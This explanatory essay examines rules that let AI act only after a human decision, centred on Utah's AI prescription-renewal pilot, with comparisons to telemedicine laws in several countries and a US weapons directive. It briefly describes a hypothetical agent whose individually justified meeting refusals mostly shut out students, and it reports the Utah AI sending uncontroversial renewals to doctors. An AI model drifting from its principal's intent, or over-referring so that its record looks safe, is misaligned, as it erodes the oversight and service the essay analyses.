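# Restricting AI autonomy by stage of interaction: rules that let AI act only after a human has gone first

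## What does it mean to restrict AI by stage and not by task?

Restricting artificial intelligence (AI) by stage means basing what a system may do on how far a case has progressed. For example, a doctor in Utah prescribes lisinopril, a common tablet for high blood pressure. When the tablets run out, an AI run by the company Doctronic may question the patient and send the pharmacy a renewal, but it may not write the first prescription. The AI operates under a 12-month pilot agreement that the state signed in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

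A stage-based rule permits or forbids AI action according to the point reached in an interaction, such as before or after a human's first decision. A task-based rule permits or forbids AI action according to the kind of work or its risk, at whatever point it occurs. For example, suppose an AI system could authorise a pharmacist to hand over ninety lisinopril tablets. A task-based rule would treat that authorisation the same way whatever had happened earlier in the case. A stage-based rule could allow it if a clinician had already prescribed lisinopril and forbid it otherwise.

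Most real rules, including Utah's, restrict AI by both stage and task. Utah's agreement lists the medicines that the AI may renew and excludes controlled substances. Those limits are task-based, so the AI may not renew an opioid, no matter who prescribed it before. The agreement also restricts the AI by stage. For example, the blood-pressure drugs lisinopril and losartan are both on the list. Lisinopril gives some patients a cough, and a doctor may then switch them to losartan. The AI may renew either drug for a patient who already takes it, but it may not make the switch.

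"May renew but may not start" describes only this agreement, not Utah's policy as a whole. In October 2026 the state allowed an AI from another company, Nolla Health, to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). That permission depends on which medical condition the AI treats. Vaidya reported that this pilot and two others approved with it could eventually run without human review (*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026).

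A stage-based rule makes an AI's permission to act depend on whether a human has already made a decision, not on how hard the task is. An AI that diagnosed high blood pressure better than any doctor would still have to wait for a doctor to prescribe a drug before it could renew the prescription. Starting a drug and renewing it can also be seen as two tasks of different difficulty. A first prescription requires a diagnosis and a choice among drugs, while a renewal mostly requires checking that nothing important has changed. This difference may be part of the rule's appeal.

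### An older meaning of "stage"

Research on automation already uses "stage" in another sense. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Later writers often call these functions the stages of automation. A designer can set each one anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can have four different settings. Parasuraman and his colleagues judged a setting first by its effect on the performance of the people who work with the machine, then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

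These are stages of processing within one decision. A lisinopril renewal passes through all four. The AI reads a photograph of the label and asks about side effects, checks for harmful interactions with other drugs, decides whether to renew, and transmits the prescription. A first prescription would pass through the same stages, and if an AI handled both cases alone, both would count as highly automated at every stage in the model of Parasuraman and colleagues. A stage-based rule separates them because its stages are points in the course of a case, such as before anyone has assessed the patient or after a doctor has chosen a drug. A regulator could combine the two ideas, for example by letting an AI collect a new patient's history but reserving the first choice of drug for a person.

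*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces levels of automation from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment, through the model from 2000, to present-day levels for AI systems. Such scales grade how much a machine does without a person, but they don't specify at what point in a case it may start.

### Three ways for a human to go first

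First contact is the opening encounter in a case, before anyone has assessed it. A rule of human first contact reserves that encounter for a person and lets the AI take part afterwards. Telemedicine services that accept only returning patients work on a similar principle, with a remote doctor in place of the AI. The rule requires a meeting but no particular outcome from it. A doctor who once saw the patient about a sprained ankle has satisfied it, even if nobody measured the patient's blood pressure.

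That visit would not be enough under a rule that requires a human originating decision, which is a decision that later AI actions continue or carry out. Examples include a first prescription and an approved plan of work. Under such a rule, the AI can act only in follow-up, meaning any later step in a case that already has an originating decision. In Utah's renewal pilot, for example, the AI can renew lisinopril only because a clinician chose it.

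Under human-initiated escalation, the AI takes part only when a person calls for it. A doctor who cannot settle on a diagnosis might ask an AI for suggestions and otherwise work without one. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted diagnosis, lists this "request-driven" arrangement among the three that researchers most often study in clinical decision-making. The doctor can ask at any point, even before giving the case much thought, so the arrangement does not guarantee that a person judges the case first. Under AI-initiated escalation, by contrast, the AI works by default and decides when to hand a case to a person.

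All of these rules differ from final human approval, in which the AI goes first and a person signs off. Suppose that an AI studied a new patient's readings and proposed lisinopril, and a doctor then approved it. The doctor would have authorised the prescription after seeing the AI's answer, which invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A stage-based rule can take that pressure off the first decision, provided that the human makes it without the AI's advice, but it may leave no human reviewing the later steps. It concentrates human attention on the decision from which the other acts follow, whereas final approval spreads that attention, perhaps thinly, over every act.

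Experiments on decision-making make a related distinction. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) separates an AI-first workflow, in which people see a recommendation and accept or reject it, from a human-first workflow, in which they commit to a provisional decision before seeing one. In the clinical version of the human-first workflow, described in *Do I Trust the AI?*, the physician makes an initial judgement and the AI adds suggestions. In both workflows the AI only advises and the person makes the final decision, whereas under a stage-based rule the AI may go on to act alone. These experiments can therefore help explain the human's opening decision, but they are poor evidence about what happens after the AI takes over.

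The two arrangements can also overlap. For the first 250 patients in Utah's renewal pilot, a physician must review each of the AI's decisions before a renewal goes to the pharmacy. During this period, one clinician has already made the original decision to prescribe, and a second gives final approval to the renewal. Review then becomes lighter. A schedule that reduces human review as an AI system builds up a record of reviewed cases is called a phase-in.

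### AI agents

The question of who goes first also arises for AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment, such as fetching information from a website or clicking a button for its user. There is no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI emphasizes the independent completion of tasks, whereas Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Doctronic's system, which questions the patient, reaches a decision and transmits the prescription, is an agent under Feng and colleagues' definition. They rank agents by the user's role, in order of increasing autonomy for the agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the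 work and the agent acts only on request, much like human-initiated escalation. They also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. A stage-based rule is one such decision, which gives the AI more autonomy after the human's first decision than before it.

### The five parts of a stage-based rule

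"A human must go first" is too vague to apply. The rule must specify who has to act first, what counts as acting, what the AI takes over from that person, how long its permission lasts and when the case goes back to a person. The agreement of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy covers all five points for prescriptions, but some of them are harder to settle for software agents.

In Utah, a licensed healthcare provider must have acted first. This is a wide group, because the state has in recent years extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, according to Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement. Where AI agents are involved, a rule must also say explicitly that the first actor has to be human. Feng and colleagues define a user as the entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request. In their example,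 a person puts a medical question to a chatbot, which then calls on a specialised medical agent and so becomes that agent's user. Under this definition, a rule that requires "the user" to go first would let one AI open a case for another.

Whether a human has acted first depends partly on what can be proved. Utah's rule requires an existing prescription. The patient submits a photograph of an old label or the pill bottle, and the AI compares the details with the records of Surescripts, a network that carries prescription information between American prescribers and pharmacies. A match is good evidence that a clinician prescribed the drug, but much weaker evidence that the clinician examined the patient carefully. For a software agent, the obvious first human act is the request that starts it. If typing a request is enough, though, nearly every agent with a human user already complies, and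 the rule would change little. Plan approval, in which a human consents to an agent's proposed steps before the agent carries them out, demands more of the person. But when the agent drafts the plan, as it does in two of the examples that Feng and colleagues work through, the human is reacting to a machine's proposal, and the arrangement starts to resemble final approval moved to an earlier point.

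How much the AI can do also depends on what the human has already decided. Doctronic's AI is given a drug, a dose and a schedule, and it may not modify the earlier treatment plan, so nearly everything about the next prescription is fixed before it begins. An agent might instead be given a budget or a goal, which leaves far more room. If the doctor had set the goal of keeping the patient's blood pressure below a certain figure, then raising the dose or changing to losartan would count as carrying out the doctor's decision. A loosely worded initial decision can therefore give the AI the very choices that the rule meant to keep for a person.

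An AI's permission to act can expire after a set time or a set number of steps, and Utah uses both limits. Each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days, and the patient may have only a limited number of renewals, which varies by drug, before seeing a clinician in person or by telehealth. That visit is a checkpoint, where a human must reassess the case before the AI may continue. If a drug's limit were three renewals of 90 days each, one human decision would support 270 days of treatment beyond the doctor's own supply. A rule that limited only the length of each renewal would let the AI keep renewing indefinitely.

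A case may also need to go back to a person before the permission expires. Under the Utah agreement, the patient can request a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts about a renewal can refer it to one. The AI must also escalate a case when the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, when information conflicts, when the case is too complex, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. This AI-initiated escalation depends on the AI noticing that the case has changed since the doctor saw it. The AI asks about new medical events and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests that the drug requires, but it relies on the patient's own account for much of this. A patient on lisinopril whose kidney function has declined may feel well and have nothing to report.

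## Where do such rules already exist?

Most laws that require a human to go first date from before AI could prescribe. They regulate doctors who treat patients by video, telephone or text message, and they either require an in-person visit first or loosen the restrictions on remote treatment after one. Newer, separate rules regulate AI in medicine, and those in China and India prohibit AI from prescribing at any stage. Utah's renewal pilot, in which the AI takes the later step, therefore has few direct precedents. One is a US military directive on weapons that attack targets a person has selected.

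### China: a diagnosis in person, then treatment online

Before 2018, Chinese companies sold what they called light consultations. These came without a prescription or treatment plan but were not clearly distinct from a medical diagnosis, according to Wang, Zou and colleagues' *Accessibility, Cost, and Quality of an Online Regular Follow-Up Visit Service* (2024). In 2018 the General Office of China's cabinet, the State Council (2018), allowed hospitals to offer online follow-up for some common and chronic diseases. The health ministry (the National Health Commission) and the agency for traditional medicine then wrote detailed trial measures, *互联网诊疗管理办法（试行）* (2018), which took effect on 17 July 2018. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, still lists these measures as the operative rules in June 2026.

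Article 16 of the measures forbids doctors from treating first-visit patients online. Suppose a woman with high blood pressure wants to see a doctor online. The doctor must have her medical records and confirm that a physical hospital or clinic has already diagnosed the condition. The doctor may then treat her and prescribe for that same diagnosis. If her condition changes and she needs to be examined in person, the doctor must end the online consultation at once and direct her to a physical institution.

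This is stricter than a rule of human first contact, because an earlier visit about a sprained ankle would not help her. But it is looser than Utah's agreement in that the online doctor must keep to the diagnosis but may change the drug. The doctor may move her from lisinopril to losartan, for example, which Utah's AI may not do. China can leave this choice open because whoever acts second is also a doctor, who must have at least three years of independent clinical experience. The measures also set a task-based limit by banning online prescriptions for narcotic or psychotropic drugs.

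The measures do not limit how old the diagnosis can be or require the patient to return to the institution that made it. Hospitals have filled these gaps in different ways. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 36 Beijing institutions for *Bridging Policy and Practice in Telemedicine Follow-Up Identification* and found that 22 accepted only their own earlier patients and 11 required a visit within the past six months.

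The National Health Commission tightened the requirement to prove that a first visit has taken place in its detailed supervision rules, *互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）* (2022), in force since 8 February 2022. Patients must now supply a record with a clear diagnosis, such as outpatient notes or a hospital discharge summary. The doctor keeps a copy and judges whether the patient qualifies. If the consultation turns out to be a first visit, the doctor must end it.

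China has also begun to relax the ban on online first visits. Since early 2026, two children's hospitals in Beijing have offered them in three specialties: growth and development, nutrition, and skin disease. Wang (2026) reported in *Initial online pediatric consultations offered* that the city's health commission chose these specialties because many patients travel from outside Beijing and because the risks of online diagnosis are manageable. A paediatric expert quoted by Li and Peng (2026) of the Xinhua news agency, in *就医更便民 我国开启互联网诊疗首诊试点*, explained that children in these specialties are usually in a stable condition and that diagnosis depends more on questions and on what a doctor can see, for example in a photograph of the skin.

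The pilot thus replaces a stage-based rule with a task-based one, since eligibility now depends on the type of illness rather than on whether the child has already seen a doctor. Doctors still need at least a year's experience of online follow-up before offering first visits, and they must also complete training and pass an assessment. A guardian must be present, and the doctor must end the session if the child's condition turns out to be unsuitable for remote diagnosis. The National Health Commission planned to evaluate the pilot in December 2026, as Li and Peng reported, and may then extend first visits to other specialties.

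### Japan and South Korea: first visits with conditions

Japan's Medical Practitioners' Act forbids doctors from treating patients or prescribing without personally examining them. For years the health ministry took this to mean that a first visit should in principle be face to face, and its 2018 guidelines on online care kept that principle. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the ministry temporarily let doctors see new patients by telephone or video. In January 2022 it revised the guidelines to permanently allow first visits online.

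Under the revised guidelines, a patient's regular doctor should in principle conduct a first online visit. Another doctor may do so after obtaining enough of the patient's medical history from existing records, or after a separate conversation in which doctor and patient decide whether online care is suitable. No doctor may prescribe narcotics or psychotropic drugs at a first online visit. A doctor who does not know the patient's underlying illnesses also may not prescribe drugs that need special safety management, or more than seven days' supply of any drug. In December 2025 the Japanese parliament amended the Medical Care Act to give online care an explicit basis in statute, and those provisions are due to take effect in April 2026.

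South Korea's rules show how much the definition of a returning patient affects who qualifies for remote care. The country allowed remote care as an emergency measure in 2020 and replaced it with a pilot scheme in June 2023. Under the pilot's original terms, a patient generally needed to have seen a doctor in person for the same illness within the past 30 days, or within the past year for listed chronic diseases. In December 2023 the health ministry widened this to any patient whom the same institution had seen in the past six months, for any illness.

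In December 2025 South Korea's National Assembly amended the Medical Service Act to permit remote care permanently. The amendment takes effect in late December 2026, a year after its promulgation. It directs remote care mainly to local clinics and to patients who have received in-person care within a set period. It leaves the length of that period, the most contested number, to the health ministry. Patients without such a record may still consult a doctor remotely, but under restrictions on where they live and what the doctor may prescribe.

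### India: a drug list for each stage

India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, which the national medical regulator issued in March 2020, allow remote first consultations and restrict what the doctor may prescribe at each stage. They also define the stages more exactly than most such rules. A consultation counts as follow-up if the patient returns to the same doctor, about the same condition, within six months of an in-person consultation. It stops counting as follow-up if the patient has new symptoms outside that condition or, unusually, if the doctor does not recall the earlier treatment.

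The guidelines sort medicines into four groups:

- List O contains relatively safe medicines, such as those sold over the counter. A doctor may recommend them at any stage and by any means of communication.
- List A contains medicines that a doctor may prescribe at a first consultation, provided that it takes place by video, and may renew at follow-up.
- List B contains medicines that a doctor may add at follow-up to treatment that began in person for the same condition.
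- The prohibited list covers narcotics, psychotropic substances and certain other tightly controlled drugs, which no doctor may prescribe remotely.

A typical use of List B is adding a second blood-pressure drug when the first is not working well enough. India therefore allows a kind of adjustment at follow-up that Utah's agreement does not let the AI make. The lists combine the two types of rule, since the prohibited list depends only on the task, while the difference between List A and List B depends on what has already happened in the case. The regulator issued new conduct rules with their own telemedicine provisions in August 2023 but suspended them within weeks, which left the 2020 guidelines in place.

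### The United States: one examination before a controlled drug

The Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008 requires a practitioner to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants, over the internet. The law is named after a California teenager who died in 2001 after taking painkillers he had bought online. It makes exceptions for telemedicine, including one for a patient who is physically in a registered hospital or clinic during the remote consultation.

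The act sets no expiration date for the examination, so under federal law a single meeting can support remote prescriptions for years, although state law and professional standards may require more. The act is looser on this point than Utah's agreement, which limits the number of renewals.

The Drug Enforcement Administration, which enforces the act, largely suspended the examination requirement in March 2020 because of the pandemic. It has repeatedly extended the waiver together with the health department, and the fourth extension runs until 31 December 2026. In January 2025 the agency proposed a special registration that would let some practitioners prescribe controlled drugs without ever meeting the patient. It also issued a separate rule for buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, that allows an initial supply of up to six months after a remote consultation and so moves the examination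 from the start of treatment to a later checkpoint.

### What the same countries allow AI to do

All these visit rules assume that the patient is dealing with a doctor, but China's 2022 supervision rules also cover the possibility that there is no doctor. Article 13 requires doctors to verify their identity before seeing patients and bars AI software from posing as a doctor or standing in for one. Article 21 requires the treating doctor to write each prescription personally and strictly forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

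Neither article makes an exception for returning patients. Apart from pilots, these are almost the only patients whom Chinese hospitals may treat online, so the ban on AI prescribing applies at the same stage that Utah has opened to AI. Doctronic's system could not renew lisinopril for a patient of a Chinese online hospital, even if a doctor had prescribed the same tablet many times. An AI may still be the first to question a patient in China, where Chambers lists AI-assisted sorting of symptoms among the common consumer services. China's restriction on AI therefore depends on the task, although its restriction on doctors depends on the stage.

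Later documents have kept AI in a supporting role. In May 2026 China's drug regulator issued a compliance guide for online sales of prescription medicines, which Legal Daily covered in *处方药网售新规要求实名购药严禁人工智能替代审方* (2026). The guide requires a diagnosis first, then a prescription, and only then a sale. Wu Yiwen, a legal scholar at Wuhan University, told the newspaper that some platforms had reversed this order by letting customers choose a drug, supplying a prescription afterwards, and having an AI check it within seconds. Under the guide, only licensed pharmacists may check prescriptions. Jiang Yang, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, warned that a platform would still break the rules if an AI did the screening and a pharmacist approved the results only as a formality. The guide also requires a reasonable limit on how many prescriptions each pharmacist reviews per day, which may be easier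 to enforce than careful review.

In June 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee also published draft security guidelines for AI in health care. Physicians remain the decision-makers under the draft, as Lexis China reported in *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The rules are less settled when a doctor consults an AI during an in-person visit, since the 2022 supervision rules apply only to online care. In November 2026 a video spread of a doctor consulting an AI chat while seeing a patient with high blood pressure. In *厘清AI诊疗的法治边界* (2026), published by the legal news site 法治网, commentators pointed out that five government agencies had given AI an assisting role in 2025, but that specific rules on its use in diagnosis and on liability were still lacking. Some of them, including the hospital-law adviser Zheng Xueqian,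 favour rules that vary with the risk and with how far AI intervenes at each step of care. Such rules, which are still only a proposal, could take account of the stage of interaction.

A single provision in India's 2020 guidelines has a similar effect. AI systems may help a doctor evaluate, diagnose or manage a patient, but they may not counsel patients or prescribe, and the doctor must communicate with the patient directly. The guidelines' drug lists do not allow an AI to do more at follow-up. In Japan, a health ministry notice of December 2018 treats diagnostic AI as a support tool and makes the doctor responsible for the final judgement.

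These countries therefore offer strong precedent for treating returning patients differently from new ones, but very little for letting an AI handle a returning patient alone. A government that trusts a second doctor to continue a first doctor's work has not agreed to let an AI do the same. The second doctor can notice that the original diagnosis was wrong and act on it, and is personally answerable for missing it.

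### Weapons that follow a human's choice of target

Outside medicine, some payment rules let a customer's first approval cover a series of later charges. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies a comparable idea to weapons, where the party that acts second is a machine. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023.

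The directive separates weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. For example, if an operator picks out a ship and fires a homing missile at it, the missile may steer itself, track the ship and strike without further approval, and still count as semi-autonomous. If the missile instead searches an area and selects which ship to attack, it is autonomous, even if its sensors and steering are identical.

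Before the human decides, a semi-autonomous system may also find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention and rank them, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. The human starts the attack, but may be choosing from a list the system drew up. This raises the same concern about automation bias as when a user approves a plan that an AI agent drafted.

The operator's choice also limits what the weapon may do afterwards. A semi-autonomous system must be designed not to select and attack new targets on its own if it loses contact with its operator. How much the weapon can still select depends on how broadly the operator chose. If the operator chose a particular ship, the missile has almost nothing left to select, but if the operator chose a "specific target group", it may pick among several vehicles.

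The directive allows autonomous weapons, but most must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which a human selects the target, are exempt from that review. A missile usually strikes within minutes of the operator's decision, so the directive offers little guidance on a human decision that an AI continues to rely on for months.

### The rules compared

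| Rule | Who goes first | What may follow | When the permission lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 measures and 2022 supervision rules | A physical institution diagnoses a common or chronic disease | A doctor treats the same diagnosis online; AI may not prescribe | When the patient needs examination in person; no fixed period |
| China, 2026 Beijing pilot | Nobody; first visits may take place online | A qualified doctor diagnoses and treats children in three specialties | When the case proves unsuitable for online care; the pilot ends with 2026 |
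| Japan, guidelines as revised in 2022 | In principle the patient's regular doctor; otherwise a doctor who obtains the history | Online care, with tighter drug limits at a first visit | When online care is no longer suitable |
| South Korea, law passed in December 2025 | A doctor sees the patient in person | Remote care, mainly by clinics; new patients face more restrictions | At the end of a period that the health ministry sets |
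| India, 2020 guidelines | For follow-up, the same doctor sees the patient in person | The doctor may add List B drugs remotely; AI may not prescribe | After six months, with new symptoms, or if the doctor does not recall the case |
| United States, Ryan Haight Act | A practitioner examines the patient in person once | The practitioner prescribes controlled drugs remotely | No expiry in the act; a waiver of the examination runs to 31 December 2026 |
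| United States, Directive 3000.09 | An operator selects the target or target group | A semi-autonomous weapon tracks and attacks it | The permission never extends beyond the selected targets, even if contact is lost |

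## Why should a human go first, and how long does that decision stay good?

Under a stage-based rule, a patient may keep getting prescription renewals for most of a year based on one appointment. Several arguments support relying on a single human decision for that long, but most of them are weaker six months after the decision than on the day it was made.

### What the first meeting settles

A doctor seeing a patient with high blood pressure for the first time has many questions to answer. Nerves may have raised the reading, kidney disease may be the underlying cause, or the patient may be pregnant, in which case lisinopril could harm the fetus. An examination and some blood tests answer most of these questions. Whoever handles the next prescription only has to find out whether any of the answers has changed. An AI that could not safely diagnose a new patient might still handle renewals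 well, because the doctor has already done the hardest part.

This argument assumes that the answers stay accurate. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. He was particularly worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilot, accepts part of this objection. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, because whether a dose is still right depends on what has happened to the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood since the last visit.

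The AI also receives the doctor's conclusion from the first meeting, but much less of the information that resolved the doctor's uncertainty. Surescripts can show that the patient collected lisinopril and at what dose, but the doctor's notes may stay in the clinic's files. Those notes might mention a borderline kidney test and a plan to repeat it in three months.

The office replies that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refill requests with little review of recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. The doctor is a fair comparison, but the pharmacist is a weaker one, as the office recognises, because a pharmacist talks to the customer face to face and may remember the case. The information argument therefore works well for facts that rarely change, such as an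 allergy, and poorly for anything a doctor would want to measure again.

### An AI that can only continue

Having a human go first also limits what the AI can do. Even if Doctronic's system made a mistake at every renewal, it could only extend a treatment that a clinician once thought suitable and that the patient has already taken. An AI that wrote first prescriptions could go wrong in many more ways. The limit is easy to enforce from outside the AI system, since a simple program can compare the renewal with the earlier prescription without any medical judgement.

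But continuing a treatment can be a mistake. In a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill calls for a new assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. A doctor who prescribes a short course of the steroid prednisone, for example, means the course to end, so repeating the same drug at the same dose would go against the original decision.

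The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* describes the use of medicines as a continuous process that includes monitoring and deprescribing (reducing or stopping a drug the patient no longer needs). A rule that only lets AI renew prescriptions keeps it from starting the wrong drug, but also prevents it from managing treatment this way. The AI can refuse a renewal or send the patient to a doctor, but it cannot correct the prescription itself.

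A human's initial decision constrains an AI less when it sets a goal than when it sets a dose. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group who lets an AI agent manage her correspondence and meetings. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Over a week, however, most of the meetings it declines are with her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would never have approved that pattern, even though no single refusal broke her instructions.

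### Who answers for what follows

If a renewal harms a patient, the patient can at least identify the clinician who chose the drug. Unlike an AI, that clinician can explain the choice and lose a licence over it.

Baum and colleagues defend holding a person responsible in this way. They separate answerability, a duty to explain and justify what happened, from blame. The head of the research group has a duty to look after her students. She cannot read the dozens of messages her agent handles each hour, so she fulfils that duty by specifying what the agent may do, what it should protect and when it must ask her, and then by checking the results and revising her instructions. If a student still loses supervision, she owes that student an answer even if she did nothing wrong. She might justify the agent's refusals, or excuse herself because she could not have foreseen the problem. She is open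 to blame only if she can do neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to such views, arguing that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that an earlier opportunity is enough. The head of the group could not stop a particular refusal, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against refusals of that kind.

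This defence applies much better to a person who sends an agent to work than to the doctor in Utah. The doctor prescribed lisinopril but did not choose Doctronic, write its instructions or check its results, and may not know that it renewed the prescription. The company and the state had the opportunity to take precautions.

The doctor may get the blame anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. The term compares the operator, who protects the technology by absorbing blame, to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

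Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. But ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze.

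These examples concern public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and the operators were present when things went wrong. A doctor who prescribed a drug months earlier is further from the event. That distance might protect the doctor or leave them answering for acts they never saw. Elish also gives a case where the operator escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time those accidents became public, months of inquiry had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer.

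Experiments support Elish's concern. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which about 1,800 people considered a mistake by a two-member team handling loans at a bank, with no indication of which member had caused it. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human. Because the teammates worked together, the experiments did not test whether the effect also occurs under a stage-based rule, where the human finishes before the AI starts.

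Reducing a person's control may not shift responsibility to anyone else. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) gave people overseeing an AI one, two, four or six ways to intervene. The number of options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be.

Public policy can make this problem worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that they rely on people to catch algorithmic errors that people usually miss. It also argued that such policies let agency leaders and vendors pass the blame to frontline staff. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

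Green's evidence about missed errors concerns people who judge an algorithm's output as it is produced, so it is only indirectly relevant to a human who decides before the AI is involved. Green sees promise in asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them an algorithm's suggestion. The argument about blame applies directly, because a state could cite the original prescription to make a poorly tested renewal system look safe, then blame the prescriber if the system failed.

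The legal position is clearer when an AI only advises. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts then hold the professional responsible for the final decision, because the professional can reject the advice. A doctor has no such chance when an AI renews a prescription without the doctor seeing it. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that American malpractice law may also require clinicians to check whether patients have received prescribing advice from chatbots.

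*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that holding a person accountable is fair only if they have discretion as well as something to lose. The prescriber chose lisinopril but had no discretion over its renewal, so a fair rule would hold the prescriber responsible for the choice and the company responsible for the renewal. Utah's office has proposed removing Doctronic's malpractice disclaimer. Users of software agents need the same protection. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against placing people in a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability, which could easily happen to a user who approves a long plan with one click.

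### Consent, and people who have no doctor

At a first meeting, the doctor can also explain the drug's purpose, its likely side effects and the alternatives, and the patient can refuse it. The AI then continues a treatment the patient has already accepted from a person. This matters to anyone who would not start a lifelong medicine on a machine's advice.

Agreeing to take lisinopril doesn't mean agreeing to let an AI renew it, so Utah also requires Doctronic to tell patients they are dealing with an AI. The patient's relationship with the doctor may weaken too once the AI takes over renewals. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. A rule that relies on this relationship at the start may therefore remove some of the visits that maintain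 it.

A more serious objection is that the rule shuts out people without a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults lack a primary care provider, and notes that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. AI renewals can help some of these people, such as a patient whose doctor has retired, but they can't help someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure.

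Requiring a human to go first protects people from bad decisions by an AI, but it may leave them with no decision at all. The delay does little harm if a doctor is available next week, but much more if the wait is six months. A government that adopts such a rule therefore has a reason to make first appointments easier to get.

### Starting where mistakes do less harm

Follow-up is also a good stage for learning how well an AI works. Renewals are common, their errors should usually do less harm than errors in a first prescription, and reviewers can compare each one with a clinician's earlier choice. A regulator could collect thousands of reviewed renewals before allowing anything riskier. Utah's office defends its pilot partly by arguing that nobody can yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are, and that the pilot will produce the missing data.

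But those data will mostly be about renewals. An AI could complete thousands of renewals without making a single diagnosis, so a good record in follow-up is weak evidence of how well it would do at first contact.

The patients may also be unusual, since they chose to use an AI, and the office lists this self-selection as an unknown. The AI's caution affects the record too, because an AI that hands over every slightly difficult case will look safe on the cases it keeps. Zach Boyd, who heads the office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Doctronic's system often referred uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

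Small samples are also a problem, even for judging renewals alone. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one renewal in 83, at 95% confidence.

Evidence about how an AI handles first contact is equally weak support for letting it renew prescriptions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, as of July 2026, the only publication about Doctronic's technology covered 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's diagnoses matched the doctors' 80% of the time. The study did not test whether the AI can recognise a patient who should stop taking a drug. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. By the same reasoning, any later move from renewals to first prescriptions would need its own trial.

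### How long the decision stays good

The objections about changing cases matter more the faster the original decision goes out of date. A simple model can illustrate this, although its numbers are not estimates for any real drug.

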